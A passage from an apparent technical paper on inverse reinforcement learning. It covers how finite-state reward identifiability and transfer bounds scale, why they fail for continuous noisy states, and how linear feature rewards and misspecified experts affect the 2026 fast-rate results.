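The 2024 theorems apply to finite sets of states and actions, and their bounds loosen quickly as these sets grow. The weights of the states sum to one, so ν_min is at most 1/|S|, and the multiplier 1/(ησ) grows at least as fast as |S|³. Dividing each of six coordinates of a robot's state into ten intervals gives a million states, which contributes a factor of 10¹⁸.

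The angle between the non-constant parts of the two shaping subspaces also has no positive lower limit if the state is continuous and every transition adds some smooth noise, so the two-source theorem gives no bound. A potential v that oscillates rapidly across the state space then averages out to almost nothing at the next step, and the shaping change v − γPv is almost equal to v, whatever the dynamics are. Any two such environments therefore have nearly the same shaping changes for such potentials. The problem arises partly because every function is allowed as a reward, while few real tasks have rewards that oscillate like this.

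Restricting the reward to a linear combination ⟨w, φ(s,a)⟩ of known features avoids both problems. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour take this approach in their 2026 results on fast rates, which allow continuous states and actions. Their Hessian has one row and column per feature, however many states there are. With deterministic transitions and a fixed starting state, it equals the covariance of the feature totals along the expert's trajectories, divided by τ. We can estimate this covariance by simulation without listing the states.

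These results concern the source. Villin and colleagues bound regret in a target by comparing Hessians, but they define their setting for finite state and action spaces. The results of Metelli and colleagues, those of Lazzati and Metelli, and the rank tests for exact transfer are also tabular.

The first problem of this section can also arise with features. The 2026 rates assume that the expert is optimal for some w^E. If the driver in the demonstrations also cares about something that no feature measures, such as the view from the road, no w^E reproduces the driver's reward exactly, and more demonstrations can't remove the resulting error.
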